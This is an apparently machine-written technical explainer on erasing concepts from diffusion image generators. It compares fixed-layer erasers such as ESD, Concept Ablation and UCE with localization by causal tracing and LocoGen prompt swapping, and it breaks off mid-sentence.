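# Using causal localization to choose which layers of a diffusion model to edit when erasing a concept

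## Image generators, concept erasure and the case for locating a concept first

Concept erasure changes a trained image generator so that it no longer produces a chosen concept, such as a living painter's style, a type of object, a trademarked character, a celebrity's face or nudity. Most erasure methods change the same part of the network whatever the concept is. Some first search for the layers that control the particular concept, then change only those. The extra work of searching is worthwhile only if changing those layers gives better results than changing a fixed set chosen for all concepts.

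Erasure is an alternative to two older remedies, retraining and filtering. The makers of Stable Diffusion, the openly released generator used in most of this research, removed explicit images from the training data for version 2.0, which took 150,000 GPU-hours to train. Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues (2023), in *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, then gave versions 1.4 and 2.0 the same 4,703 prompts. Version 1.4 produced 796 images with exposed body parts, and version 2.0 still produced 417. Filtering the output takes far less computation than retraining, but anyone who has the code can switch the filter off. Erasure changes the model's weights and takes minutes. Kumari, Shechtman and colleagues (2023), in *Ablating Concepts in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, argue that every creator should be able to opt out at any time, and no developer could retrain from scratch for each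 request.

### How a prompt becomes an image

Stable Diffusion follows the design of Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021), in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*. An autoencoder, trained beforehand, compresses an image into a smaller grid of numbers called a latent, and can turn a latent back into an image. Everything else happens on latents. During training, the program takes the latent of a real image, adds random noise $\epsilon$ in an amount that depends on a timestep $t$, and adjusts a network, the denoiser, to predict the noise:

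$$L = \mathbb{E}\,\|\epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, c, t)\|^2$$

Here $z_t$ is the noisy latent, $\theta$ is the denoiser's weights, and $c$ is the prompt, encoded as roughly one vector per word. A text encoder produces these vectors; in Stable Diffusion, it is the text half of CLIP, a pair of networks trained to match images with captions. To generate a picture, the program starts from pure noise, removes a little of the predicted noise at each of some tens of steps, and then decodes the result.

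At each step the denoiser in fact makes two predictions, one with the prompt and one with an empty prompt. This is classifier-free guidance, which Ho and Salimans (2022) introduced in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*. They blank out the prompt at random during training, so that a single network learns both tasks. Call the prediction with the prompt $\epsilon_c$ and the one with the empty prompt $\epsilon_\varnothing$. At generation time the program exaggerates the difference between them:

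$$\tilde\epsilon = \epsilon_\varnothing + \alpha\,[\epsilon_c - \epsilon_\varnothing], \qquad \alpha > 1$$

The term in brackets is the prompt's contribution, and a larger $\alpha$ pushes the image harder towards the prompt. (Ho and Salimans write the same rule with a weight $w$, where $\alpha = 1 + w$.) One of the main erasure methods uses this formula in reverse, to push the image away from the prompt.

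Stable Diffusion's denoiser is a U-Net, a network that shrinks the latent through a series of "down" blocks, passes it through a middle block and enlarges it again through "up" blocks. Basu, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing and Editing Knowledge in Text-to-Image Generative Models*, count 70 layers in it, of three types. Residual layers process the latent locally and take in the timestep. Self-attention layers let each part of the image draw on the other parts. Only the cross-attention layers read the prompt directly. In layer $i$, with $\varphi_i(z_t)$ for the image features that arrive there,

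$$Q = W_Q^{(i)}\varphi_i(z_t), \quad K = W_K^{(i)}c, \quad V = W_V^{(i)}c, \quad \text{output} = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt d}\right)V$$

where $d$ is the length of a query vector. Each position in the image forms a query, compares it with a key for every word, and takes in a mixture of the words' values, weighted by how well the keys match. Two features of this formula come back again and again in work on erasure. The matrices $W_K$ and $W_V$ act on the text alone, so a change to them alters what "Van Gogh" contributes without altering how the layer describes the image. And each layer has its own pair of matrices, while all of them receive the same text vectors $c$. An experimenter can therefore change the prompt for one layer and leave it as it was for the rest.

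A concept is not necessarily located in the cross-attention layers. Gandikota and colleagues compared two similar pictures of a car generated from different prompts. Cross-attention's contribution depended on whether the prompt contained the word "car", but self-attention contributed to the car's features either way.

### What diffusion transformers change

Newer generators replace the U-Net with a diffusion transformer, a stack of similar blocks that operates on small patches of the latent. PixArt-α, one of the models that Zarei, Basu and colleagues (2025) study in *Localizing Knowledge in Diffusion Transformers*, keeps ordinary cross-attention, but Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX use joint attention. *Scaling Rectified Flow Transformers for High-Resolution Image Synthesis* (2024) describes this design. Text and image have separate weights, but every block joins the two sequences for attention,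 so image patches and words attend to each other. In that paper's tests, the design beat a transformer with cross-attention on validation loss, image quality and match with the prompt.

Concept erasure is harder in multimodal diffusion transformers such as FLUX than in U-Nets, because they have no separate set of cross-attention layers to edit. Each block also updates the text vectors and passes them to the next, whereas in a U-Net they stay constant, a difference that *Rare Text Semantics Were Always There in Your Diffusion Transformer* (2025) stresses. An edit to the text side of an early block therefore affects all the later ones. *ConceptAttention* (2025) notes that FLUX also combines two kinds of layers, some that keep text and image in separate streams and others that process them in a single stream.

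Z-Image, a recent generator, has only a single stream, in which the same query, key and value matrices process both words and image patches. In *Z-Erase*, Jiang, Fan and colleagues (2026) applied existing fine-tuning erasers directly to Z-Image and got noise instead of pictures. The weights that process the concept's name also produce the image, so changing them to suppress the concept ruined the image. Restricting the weight changes to the text positions made the existing erasers usable. This is an extreme case, but it shows that the choice of what to change can determine whether erasure works at all.

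### Two ways to erase

The first way is fine-tuning, that is, further training towards a new goal. Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD), the method of Gandikota and colleagues, needs only the concept's name. Its starting point is a distribution in which an image becomes less likely the more it looks like the concept:

$$P_\theta(x) \propto \frac{P_{\theta^*}(x)}{P_{\theta^*}(c \mid x)^{\eta}}$$

The asterisk marks a frozen copy of the original model, $c$ is now the concept to erase, and $\eta$ sets the strength. Bayes' rule turns $P(c \mid x)$ into quantities that the model can already estimate. Taking gradients of the logarithm then gives a target for the noise prediction:

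$$\epsilon_\theta(z_t, c, t) \leftarrow \epsilon_{\theta^*}(z_t, t) - \eta\,[\epsilon_{\theta^*}(z_t, c, t) - \epsilon_{\theta^*}(z_t, t)]$$

This is the guidance formula with $-\eta$ in place of $\alpha$, hence the name negative guidance. In each training step, the model being trained partly denoises an image for the prompt "Van Gogh". The frozen copy then predicts the noise with and without that prompt. The formula combines them into a target on the opposite side of the unprompted prediction from the prompted one, and a gradient step moves the trained model's prediction toward that target. Erasure takes a thousand such steps. For transformers that predict the direction from noise to image instead of the noise, Jiang and colleagues use the same formula with that direction in place of $\epsilon$.

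ESD specifies what the model should move away from and leaves open what should appear instead. Concept Ablation, the method of Kumari and colleagues, fills that gap with an anchor concept, a generic substitute such as "cat" for Grumpy Cat or "painting" for a Van Gogh. They generate 1,000 images from 200 anchor prompts, add noise to them, and train the model to make the same prediction for the target prompt $c$ as for the matching anchor prompt $a$:

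$$L = \mathbb{E}\big[\,w_t\,\|\,\mathrm{sg}[\epsilon_\theta(z_t, a, t)] - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, c, t)\,\|\,\big]$$

The symbol sg means that training treats the anchor prediction as fixed, so the target moves toward the anchor. The factor $w_t$ weights the timesteps. A second loss term keeps the anchor intact, which is necessary when erasing "Grumpy Cat" because the phrase contains the anchor word "cat". Kumari and colleagues also tried a simpler variant that pairs the target's prompt with anchor images and trains as usual. It converged more slowly and did no better.

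The second way is a closed-form edit. Unified Concept Editing (UCE), which *Empty SPACE* (2026) extends, uses a formula to compute new cross-attention matrices that map the target's text vector to a substitute's output while preserving other chosen concepts. Fan, Jiang and colleagues (2026) list adversarial training as another family in *EraseAnything++*, but for the choice of layers it belongs with fine-tuning.

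### The usual fixed choices

None of these objectives dictates which weights to change. In practice researchers settle the matter once and apply the answer to every concept.

The most common choice is to edit all the cross-attention layers. The ESD-x variant trains these layers, while Concept Ablation in its usual form trains only their key and value matrices, the same ones that UCE rewrites. Gandikota and colleagues justify this choice for artists' styles by arguing that the prompt enters the model through these layers, so an edit there should take effect mainly when the prompt names the artist. *Continual Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models by Suppressing Cross-Edit Interference* (October 2026) still uses all three methods as baselines, each applied to its fixed set of cross-attention weights.

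ESD-u takes the opposite approach and edits everything in the U-Net except cross-attention. Gandikota and colleagues recommend it for nudity, which often appears in images whose prompts never mention it. Their results support this choice for their own method. On the prompts in the benchmark's sexual category, automatic classifiers flagged 35% of the original model's images, 23% after ESD-x and 12% after ESD-u, with $\eta = 3$ in both. For styles, ESD-x did better. Erasing Van Gogh's style with ESD-u also removed parts of it from pictures in other artists' styles, while ESD-x caused little such damage.

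A third option is to train the whole denoiser. Kumari and colleagues found that this worked best for removing pictures the model had memorized from its training data. Over eight such cases, the share of near-copies fell from 60.1% to 0.3%. Another option is to edit the text side and leave the denoiser unchanged. When Kumari and colleagues trained only the text embedding, they removed objects about as well as when they trained cross-attention, but a slight misspelling of the name brought the object back. *Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via High-Level Representation Misdirection* (2026) changes only the CLIP text encoder, and the edited encoder also works in FLUX.

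*Safeguard Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Human Feedback Inversion* (2024) disputes the rule of thumb for nudity. Like ESD-x, its method changes only the cross-attention layers, but it uses a different training objective and produced clearly less nudity. The paper suggests that ESD-x may have done poorly because of negative guidance rather than the choice of layers. If so, the best layers to edit depend partly on the training objective, and a comparison of layers made with one erasure method may not hold for another.

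### Measuring removal and spillover

An eraser has two goals, which Tu, Li and colleagues (2026) state formally in *Mass Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models with Concept Hierarchy*. Prompts for the target concept should stop producing it, and all other prompts should produce what they did before. Failure at the second goal is called spillover, and it tends to affect concepts related to the target first. For example, Tu and colleagues show that Stable Diffusion loses its ability to draw a plain "person" as they erase more celebrities. In *Erased but Recoverable*, Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026) add a third goal, that the erasure should survive when users later fine-tune the model for other purposes.

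The most widely used measure is the CLIP score, which is the similarity between the vectors CLIP produces for an image and a text. Kumari and colleagues take a low score between the new images and the words "Grumpy Cat" as a sign of successful removal, and a high score between pictures of other cat breeds and their names as a sign of little spillover. For artistic style, Zarei and colleagues consider CLIP less reliable and use CSD (Contrastive Style Descriptors), a network whose vectors represent an image's style more than its content. Comparing the vectors of a generated picture and a reference picture shows how much of the style remains.

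For image quality the standard is FID, the Fréchet inception distance. An image-recognition network extracts features from a large set of real images and a large set of generated ones, and FID compares the means $\mu$ and covariances $\Sigma$ of the two sets:

$$\mathrm{FID} = \|\mu_r - \mu_g\|^2 + \mathrm{Tr}\big(\Sigma_r + \Sigma_g - 2(\Sigma_r\Sigma_g)^{1/2}\big)$$

Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares generated images with reference photographs, is a crude measure of spillover. Lower scores are better. On everyday captions, Gandikota and colleagues measured an FID of 14.50 for the original model and 13.68 after erasing nudity with ESD-u, so by this measure erasure improved the model. They suspect this is because the reference photographs contain no nudity. CLIP scores on the same captions hardly changed, from 0.1592 to 0.1585.

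Damage is much easier to see in tests of specific other concepts. Gandikota and colleagues used ESD-u to erase ten object classes one at a time and checked the results with an image classifier. On average, accuracy fell from 78.2% to 12.6% on the erased class and from 78.2% to 63.2% on the nine others. Erasing the French horn removed it almost completely, cutting its accuracy from 99.6% to 0.4%, but also reduced accuracy on the other classes by a third. Churches mostly survived erasure, with accuracy at 54.2%, and sometimes the model only left off the crosses.

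Strengthening the edit also removes more of the concept but increases spillover. With nudity as the target, an edit strength of $\eta = 1$ removed 83% of cases and cut accuracy on ordinary objects by 7%, while $\eta = 10$ removed 92% and cut accuracy by 34%. Because spillover can be low just because the edit is weak, a test of which layers are better to edit has to compare spillover at similar levels of removal, or removal at similar levels of spillover.

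### The argument for locating first

Basu and colleagues present the practical benefit of localization as controlled edits to a tiny fraction of the weights. They locate concepts by causal tracing, which corrupts the prompt and checks which layer's clean activations bring the concept back. Zarei and colleagues fine-tune only the transformer blocks that their own method picks out, and they report less interference with surrounding content than when they train every block. Written out in full, the reasoning behind such work has four premises:

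1. A few layers control the concept.
2. The localization method finds those layers.
3. Changing the weights there is the most effective way to remove the concept.
4. Confining the change to those layers limits spillover.

If all four hold, an eraser that first locates the concept and edits only the layers where it finds it should beat one that edits a fixed set of layers. This is a harder test than beating an eraser that trains the whole network, because fixed-choice methods such as ESD-x and UCE already edit only a small part of it.

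The first two premises concern the model before any edit, and an experimenter can test them without changing its weights, by intervening on activations or prompts while the model runs. The other two concern what happens after an edit, and they don't follow from the first two, because knowing which layers produce a concept doesn't establish which layers are easiest to edit to remove it. Advocates of localized erasure could weaken premise 3 and still have a decent case. If the located layers were only as good as any others for removal, lower spillover would be reason enough to prefer them.

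Premise 4, that changing fewer weights causes fewer side effects, may not hold. The key and value matrices of a cross-attention layer are used for every prompt, including those that don't name the target. An edit confined to two or three layers may have to be large to remove the concept, and a large change in a few layers could disturb other content more than a slight change in all of them.

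## Causal tracing: which layers can bring a concept back

Causal tracing tests the first premise, that a few layers control the concept. The experimenter scrambles the concept's name so that the model stops drawing it, then returns one layer to the state it had before the scrambling and checks whether the concept comes back. Basu and colleagues adapted the technique from research on language models and applied it to Stable Diffusion 1.4 in 2023. They found that many layers in the denoiser could bring a concept back, but only one in the text encoder could.

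### The indirect effect

Tracing is a form of causal mediation analysis, which asks how much of a cause's influence on an outcome passes through something in between, the mediator. Here the cause is the prompt, the outcome is the picture, and the mediator is one layer's activations, the numbers that the layer outputs during a run. Write $Y(x, m)$ for a score of the picture when the prompt is $x$ and the layer's activations are $m$, and write $M(x)$ for the activations that the prompt $x$ would normally produce in that layer. If $x$ is the clean prompt and $x'$ the corrupted one, the layer's indirect effect is

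$$Y(x', M(x)) - Y(x', M(x'))$$

Both terms use the corrupted prompt. They differ only in one layer, which in the first term behaves as if the prompt were clean. Any improvement in the picture must therefore have come through that layer.

### Three runs of one caption

Suppose the caption is "airplane in the style of Van Gogh". In the clean run, Stable Diffusion generates the picture as usual. In the corrupted run, the program adds Gaussian noise only to the embedding of "Van Gogh", the vectors that represent those words, and the picture no longer matches the caption. The restored run uses the same noised caption, but at every denoising step the program replaces one layer's activations with those from the clean run. The altered network makes both of the predictions that classifier-free guidance combines. The program repeats the restored run for each layer, generating a new picture each time.

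Basu and colleagues trace 70 layers in the U-Net, with 26 in the down blocks, 5 in the middle block and 39 in the up blocks. Only 16 of them are cross-attention layers. The others include residual and self-attention layers, as well as feedforward layers, which transform each position of the image separately.

The text encoder has 24 layers, arranged in 12 blocks that each contain a self-attention layer and a small feedforward network. Here the experimenters restore a layer at a single token, meaning a word or a piece of one. The last token in the concept's name, such as "Gogh", turns out to be the one that matters. The partly restored text vectors then go to an unmodified denoiser.

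### From scores to a list of layers

Basu and colleagues made the captions from templates. For objects, they combined 24 things with 7 places ("A photo of a vase in a room") to get 168 captions. For style, they combined the 80 object names in MS-COCO, a standard image dataset, with seven styles, including Monet, Picasso and baroque, to get 560. The same 80 objects in seven colours gave another 560, and 14 animals doing four things, such as eating or sprinting, gave 56. They also wrote captions about viewpoint and the number of objects, but mostly set these aside because Stable Diffusion often gets them wrong even when nothing is corrupted, and tracing cannot restore what the clean model fails to draw.

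Tracing with these captions locates attributes, which are broader than the concepts people want to erase. A trace averaged over seven styles can show where style in general comes back, but not whether Van Gogh comes back through the same layers as Monet. None of the four sets covers celebrities, trademarked characters or nudity, so anyone who uses the traces to erase one of those has to assume the results apply to it too.

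Tracing all 1,344 captions through the whole U-Net takes about 94,000 restored pictures, far too many for people to judge. The score $Y$ is therefore the CLIP score between the picture and the original, uncorrupted caption $c$. For layer $a_i$, the indirect effect becomes

$$\mathrm{CLIPScore}\big(x^{\text{restored}}(a_i),\, c\big) - \mathrm{CLIPScore}\big(x^{\text{corrupted}},\, c\big)$$

and its average over the captions is the average indirect effect. In practice Basu and colleagues drop the second term. The corrupted picture for a caption is the same whichever layer they restore afterwards, so subtracting its score lowers every layer's result by the same amount and leaves the ranking as it was. (The preprint puts absolute-value bars around the difference, and the published version removes them. The bars would matter: with them, a layer that made the picture even worse could rank as high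 as one that repaired it, and the shortcut would no longer be valid.)

Basu and colleagues used human ratings to set the threshold between layers that restore the concept and layers that don't. A ranking alone doesn't provide a threshold, and CLIP scores differ only slightly between pictures that match the caption and pictures that miss it. For ten prompts per attribute, people marked whether the picture from each restored layer was faithful to the caption. The researchers then took the layers that passed on all ten prompts, averaged each layer's CLIP scores, and used the lowest average as the threshold for that attribute. Across the full set of captions, any layer that scores above the threshold counts as causal.

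The threshold turns a matter of degree into a yes or no. In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, a guide to this family of experiments in language models, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) warn against doing this when exploring a network, because many components usually contribute to a result. A threshold can make real contributors look irrelevant because none of them crosses it alone, or make one of many contributors look like the only one because it happens to push the result over.

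### In the U-Net, many layers restore a concept

Causal layers were found throughout the U-Net, most densely in the up blocks, and they differed by attribute. Restoring the first self-attention layer brought back style but not objects, actions or colours. A residual layer in the second down block restored objects, and a feedforward layer in the same block restored colours. The cross-attention layer in the middle block restored actions.

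That last case was an exception. Basu and colleagues were surprised to find that cross-attention layers were mostly not causal. When they restored the first cross-attention layer, for instance, the object stayed missing. This complicates concept erasure, because the most common fixed choice is to edit the cross-attention layers, which are the only ones that take the prompt as input.

Hardly any cross-attention layers can restore a concept alone, but they may well control it jointly. The trace probably misses this because it restores one layer at a time, while the other fifteen still receive the noised caption. Heimersheim and Nanda compare such cases to an AND gate, a circuit that needs both of its inputs. If two components must work together, restoring either one alone has no effect, so the trace misses both.

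Later layers have an advantage in this test. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that a restored component's activations come from a clean run, so they already reflect what all the earlier layers computed. Basu and colleagues tried a harsher corruption, replacing the entire caption with noise in every cross-attention layer after the restored one. In the examples they show, restoring the residual layer that is causal for objects still brought back the right object. The activations at that layer held enough information about the object for the later layers to generate it without the caption.

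The result for style needs the same caution. The first self-attention layer comes before any cross-attention layer, so within a single denoising step the prompt has not yet reached it. Its clean and corrupted activations can differ only because the partly denoised images differ, and the whole network produced those images in earlier steps. Restoring this layer at every step therefore keeps feeding the model features of a Van Gogh airplane that the clean run is already generating. This is good evidence that information about style passes through the layer, but much weaker evidence that the layer's own weights, which an eraser would change, contain anything about Van Gogh.

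For Stable Diffusion's denoiser, then, the tracing results are evidence against the first premise. Because the causal layers are so scattered, Basu and colleagues thought it would be hard to edit the U-Net precisely, so they turned to the text encoder.

### In the text encoder, one layer does

The results were much simpler in the text encoder. For all four attributes, the only causal state was the first self-attention layer at the last token of the concept's name. When Basu and colleagues restored later self-attention layers at the same token, most of the images still didn't match their captions. They also identified the same layer as causal in Stable Diffusion 2.1, which has a larger CLIP encoder.

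The first layer can probably bring a concept back because of how the encoder passes information between tokens. In CLIP's text encoder, each token can draw only on itself and the tokens before it. *TEA* (2026), a paper on erasing concepts through the text encoder, explains that the tokens after a concept's name therefore take on information about the concept, which the denoiser can also use. A repair in the first layer happens before most of this spreading, so the clean version spreads through the remaining blocks. Halfway up, the later tokens have already absorbed the noised version, and a repair comes too late.

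An experiment that disrupted the first layer instead of restoring it fits this explanation. Hong, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *TIE*, studied why image generators with CLIP encoders leave out things the prompt asks for. They masked a descriptive word, such as a colour, in one self-attention layer of the encoder, so that no token could draw on it there. Masking it in the first layer raised the share of pictures that lacked the requested concept by 58.5 percentage points, compared with 1.0 point in a middle layer. The size of the disturbance doesn't explain the difference, because masking grammatical words in the first layer shifted the text vectors 8.4 times as far as masking the descriptive word did but raised the failure rate by only 1.5 points. Hong and colleagues tested whether attributes stay attached to objects, which is narrower than whether a model can draw Snoopy. Still, their method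 differs from tracing in almost every detail and also points to the first layer.

Basu and colleagues built an eraser, DiffQuickFix, that edits just this layer. *Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via High-Level Representation Misdirection* still cites the tracing result as its reason for changing only the encoder's first block. Both are usually presented as localized methods, and they are in the sense that their designers used tracing to choose where to edit. But tracing found the same layer for objects, styles, colours and actions, so an eraser that relies on this result doesn't need to search for each new concept. Its choice of layers is fixed, as it is when an eraser edits all the cross-attention layers, but it edits fewer of them.

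### Newer models

The finding of a single causal state did not hold for newer generators. *On Mechanistic Knowledge Localization in Text-to-Image Generative Models* (Basu, Rezaei and colleagues, 2024) repeated the traces on several models, including SDXL (a later and larger Stable Diffusion) and DeepFloyd (an openly released generator whose text encoder, T5, comes from language modelling). The table combines its results with those of the 2023 paper.

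| Model | Text encoder | Single causal state in the text encoder? | Causal layers in the U-Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 1.5 | CLIP | Yes | Many, in all parts of the network |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | CLIP (larger) | Yes | Many, in all parts of the network |
| SDXL | Two CLIP encoders | No | About 5% of layers |
| DeepFloyd | T5 | No | No strong ones |

Basu, Rezaei and colleagues conclude that a single causal state arises only when a CLIP encoder is the model's only text encoder. The explanation for SDXL may be similar to the AND gate. If the noise reaches both encoders, repairing a layer in one still leaves the other sending corrupted vectors to the denoiser.

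DeepFloyd's case is easier to explain because every token in its T5 encoder draws on every other, including later ones. *Uni-AdaVD* (2026) found that CLIP concentrates an explicitly named concept near the last token of its name, whereas the T5 encoder in FLUX spreads it over the whole sequence. Repairing one layer at one token, which is enough in CLIP, would then recover only part of the concept in T5. The clear result for Stable Diffusion 1.4 therefore depended a good deal on the design of its CLIP encoder.

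In SDXL's U-Net, only one layer in twenty can bring a concept back, which may support the first premise, that a few layers are in control. In their example for objects, however, Basu, Rezaei and colleagues describe the causal layers as only slightly sparser than in Stable Diffusion 2.1. DeepFloyd provides no such support. Its U-Net draws dogs in forests well, but restoring any one layer does little to bring the dog back. The network must produce the dog somewhere, so this result shows a limit of restoring layers one at a time.

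All of these models have U-Nets. As late as 2025, Zarei and colleagues wrote that research on where image generators store concepts had dealt mainly with U-Nets. *Precise Parameter Localization for Textual Generation in Diffusion Models* (2025) did apply causal tracing to joint attention, but to find the layers that determine the words on a sign in the picture. It also replaced the added noise with a pair of ordinary prompts that differ only in the sign's wording, and copied activations from one prompt's run into the other's.

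Heimersheim and Nanda generally recommend such paired prompts. Noise is crude, and results can depend heavily on how much the experimenter adds. In language models, using slightly less noise than the original tracing experiments did can let the model answer correctly without any repair. In an image generator, a concept that survives the noise would make every layer look causal.

### Sufficient, but perhaps not necessary

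A successful trace shows that restoring a layer's clean activations is sufficient to bring the concept back when the prompt is corrupted, but not that the layer is necessary for the model to draw the concept. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) lists confusing the two among the common errors in interpretability research. An experiment finds one set of components that can change a behaviour, and readers conclude that it has found *the* mechanism, when other components may work equally well. The 2023 paper encourages this mistake by referring throughout to where a model "stores" its knowledge.

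The gap matters more for erasure than for most uses of tracing, because tracing looks for what would restore a concept to a model that cannot draw it, while erasure has to stop a model that can. The corresponding experiment would copy corrupted activations into a clean run, one layer at a time, and check whether the concept disappears. Heimersheim and Nanda call this noising, in contrast to the denoising used in tracing, and treat it as the test of necessity. They stress that neither result implies the other. Joshi and colleagues are stricter. They recommend running both tests in practice, but hold that necessity is a claim about what would have happened to a particular picture without the layer, and that settling it requires a model of what else stays fixed.

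Basu, Rezaei and colleagues traced Stable Diffusion 2.1 and found that several U-Net layers can each restore an object independently. They infer that an editor would have to change all of these layers, and add that a closed-form edit is impossible there because the layers contain nonlinear steps.

The inference holds if the layers work in parallel, because changing one leaves the others able to produce the object. But the layers could also work in series, each passing on what it received from the one before. An eraser would then need to change only one of them. Tracing can't distinguish the two cases, because restoring any one layer in a series also brings the object back, since every later layer then receives a clean signal.

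## Prompt swapping: which layers must read the concept's name

Basu, Rezaei and colleagues proposed LocoGen in the same 2024 paper that reported tracing's failures on newer models. Like erasure, LocoGen starts from a model that can draw the concept. It gives a few cross-attention layers a prompt without the concept, gives the rest the original prompt, and checks whether the concept disappears from the picture. In Stable Diffusion and SDXL, swapping the prompt in a few consecutive layers changed the concept. This seems to contradict tracing, which had found cross-attention layers mostly unimportant.

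### The direct effect

Let $c$ be the text vectors for "a house in the style of Van Gogh" and $c'$ those for "a painting". In a chosen set of cross-attention layers $C'$, the program computes the keys and values from the substitute,

$$K = W_K c', \qquad V = W_V c'$$

and in every other layer it uses $c$ as usual. If $S$ measures how well a picture matches the original prompt, the direct effect of the chosen layers is the drop

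$$S(I_{\text{clean}}) - S(I_{\text{altered}})$$

between the normal picture and the one made with the swap. As in tracing, the altered picture's score alone is enough to rank the layers.

Basu, Rezaei and colleagues call the effect direct because they change what a layer reads, whereas tracing restores a layer's activations in a corrupted run. The term is a little loose, because in mediation analysis a direct effect is the influence that does not pass through the mediator. Here, part of the measured change passes through later layers, which respond to image features that the swap has already altered. The score therefore includes all the downstream effects of withholding the name from the swapped layers.

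### A sliding window

LocoGen searches for the smallest block of neighbouring layers that controls an attribute such as style. It starts with a window of width $m = 1$ and places it at the first cross-attention layer. For each of $N$ prompts $T_i$, the program generates a picture in which the layers inside the window read the substitute prompt at every denoising step. Only the prompted half of classifier-free guidance changes, and the prediction for the empty prompt stays as it was. The program averages the CLIP scores between the pictures and their original prompts,

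$$a_j = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathrm{CLIPScore}\big(T_i,\, I_i^{(j)}\big)$$

where $j$ is the window's starting position, and then moves the window along by one. The position with the lowest average is the best candidate, because those pictures have drifted furthest from "Van Gogh". If even that average is above a preset threshold, the search begins again with $m$ one larger.

LocoGen tests only sets of adjacent layers, because testing every combination would take too much computation. SDXL has 70 cross-attention layers, which form more than 12 million sets of five but only 66 sets of five adjacent layers, and each candidate needs its own batch of pictures. As a result, if two layers at opposite ends of the network controlled a concept, LocoGen would either miss it or report the whole range of layers between them.

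The search stops at the first window width that passes the threshold, so the number of layers it reports depends on how strict the threshold is. The score falls whenever a picture stops matching the prompt, whatever the reason. For styles, the listed substitute prompt is just "a painting", which drops the house along with Van Gogh, so a window that removed the house and kept the brushwork could also score low. The published examples show houses that survive while the style disappears, but readers can't distinguish the two outcomes from the average score.

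For objects, the substitutes are more closely matched, with "Snoopy" becoming "dog", "R2D2" becoming "robot" and "Nemo" becoming "fish". The third attribute is called "facts", but the examples are mostly identities, such as who is president of the United States or the British monarch. Scoring is reversed for this attribute. The window receives "Joe Biden" or "Prince Charles", and the best position is the one whose pictures look most like the newly named person. This shows where a name can override a job title, but it does not establish where a model must read a celebrity's name to draw that celebrity.

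### The located layers

The table gives the starting position of each located window, with its width $m$ in brackets where the paper states it. OpenJourney is a version of Stable Diffusion 1.5 fine-tuned on pictures from Midjourney, a commercial image generator.

| Model | Style | Objects | "Facts" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 8 (2) | 6 (2) | 6 (2) |
| OpenJourney | 8 | 6 | 6 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 8 (3) | 8 (3) | 7 (3) |
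| SDXL | 45 (3) | 15 (5) | 45 (5) |

The widths are less certain than the positions because the body text and the caption differ on two of them. The text gives 2 for style in Stable Diffusion 2.1 and 3 for facts in SDXL, both smaller than the caption's values, which are used here.

Stable Diffusion 1.5 has 16 cross-attention layers, but the paper's list for it has 32 entries because it numbers each layer's key matrix and value matrix separately. There, entries 8 and 9 are the key and value matrices of the first cross-attention layer in the third down block, and entries 6 and 7 are those of the second cross-attention layer in the second down block. The "two adjacent layers" for style would then be a single layer. A reader who counted whole layers would instead look in the middle block and the up blocks, on the other side of the U-Net. Some doubt remains because the paper describes its method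 in terms of whole layers, and a window of three entries, as in Stable Diffusion 2.1, would separate one layer's key matrix from its value matrix. SDXL's list counts each layer once. Its style layers, 45 to 47, are in the first up block, and its object layers, 15 to 19, are in the last down block.

Basu, Rezaei and colleagues infer from OpenJourney that the locations depend more on a model's architecture than on its training data. OpenJourney is weak evidence for this, since it started from Stable Diffusion 1.5's weights as well as its architecture. Stable Diffusion 2.1 has a similar U-Net, but its object layers moved from 6 to 8. The researchers suggest that its different text encoder may be responsible.

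In all four of these models, one search finds the window of layers for a whole attribute, such as style. Van Gogh and Monet share a window, and so do Snoopy and R2D2. An erasure method that uses these results can therefore choose layers based only on whether its target is a style or an object, without a new search for each artist.

DeepFloyd is the exception because its controlling layers change with the prompt, even within one attribute. Basu, Rezaei and colleagues could alter pictures in Van Gogh's style from layer 12 but needed layer 16 for Monet's. They could alter pictures of the president from layer 12 and of the British monarch from layer 6. A separate search for each concept might therefore find layers in DeepFloyd that a fixed choice misses, although the researchers' own edits to its weights failed.

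### How much of the concept disappears

To check the located layers, Basu, Rezaei and colleagues showed five people 132 pairs of pictures. One picture in each pair came from the normal model, and the other from the same model with the swap in its located layers. The raters judged on a scale from 1 to 5 whether the attribute had changed. The main result, a verification rate of 92.58%, counts every rating above 1 as a success, even if the change was barely visible. Only 37.5% of the ratings for style reached 4.

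The study therefore supports only the claim that the located layers nearly always have some influence on the attribute. For style, most ratings fell short of the clear removal that an artist who asks for erasure would want. Every pair used the located layers, so the CLIP scores are the only evidence on whether another window would have done as well.

### Why tracing and swapping disagree

Restoring a cross-attention layer during tracing hardly ever brought a concept back, yet swapping the prompt given to one or a few of these layers could remove it. The tracing result comes from Stable Diffusion 1.4 and the swapping result from version 1.5, which has the same architecture, so the difference in models does not explain the difference in results.

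Tracing tests whether one cross-attention layer can supply Van Gogh on its own while the other fifteen read a noised name. A prompt swap tests whether the style disappears when only the layer under test misses the name and all the others read it correctly. If a layer's contribution is necessary but not sufficient, like one input of an AND gate, a prompt swap will detect it but tracing will not. The analogy is limited, because if the model needed every cross-attention layer to read the name, swapping the prompt in any window of layers would remove the style, and LocoGen would have no basis for choosing position 8.

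The two methods also replace the name with different things. Causal tracing replaces it with incoherent noise, whereas LocoGen substitutes a coherent prompt for something else. Some of the effect of swapping the prompt in a window of layers may come from those layers reading "a painting" rather than from the absence of "Van Gogh". Swapping in an empty prompt would help separate the two effects.

Causal tracing and prompt swapping test different sets of layers. Most of the layers that Basu and colleagues found causal by tracing don't read the prompt, so a prompt swap cannot test them. LocoGen's claim that a small fraction of layers controls style therefore covers only the layers where the text enters the model.

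Both findings can therefore be true. Information about a Van Gogh picture is present in many layers, while the model takes in the words "Van Gogh" mainly through a few. The first premise of localized erasure is that a few layers control the concept. The second finding matters more for that premise when the concept appears because a prompt names it.

The swap is also much closer than tracing to what a closed-form edit does. Suppose an eraser could replace the key and value matrices in the window with new ones that satisfy

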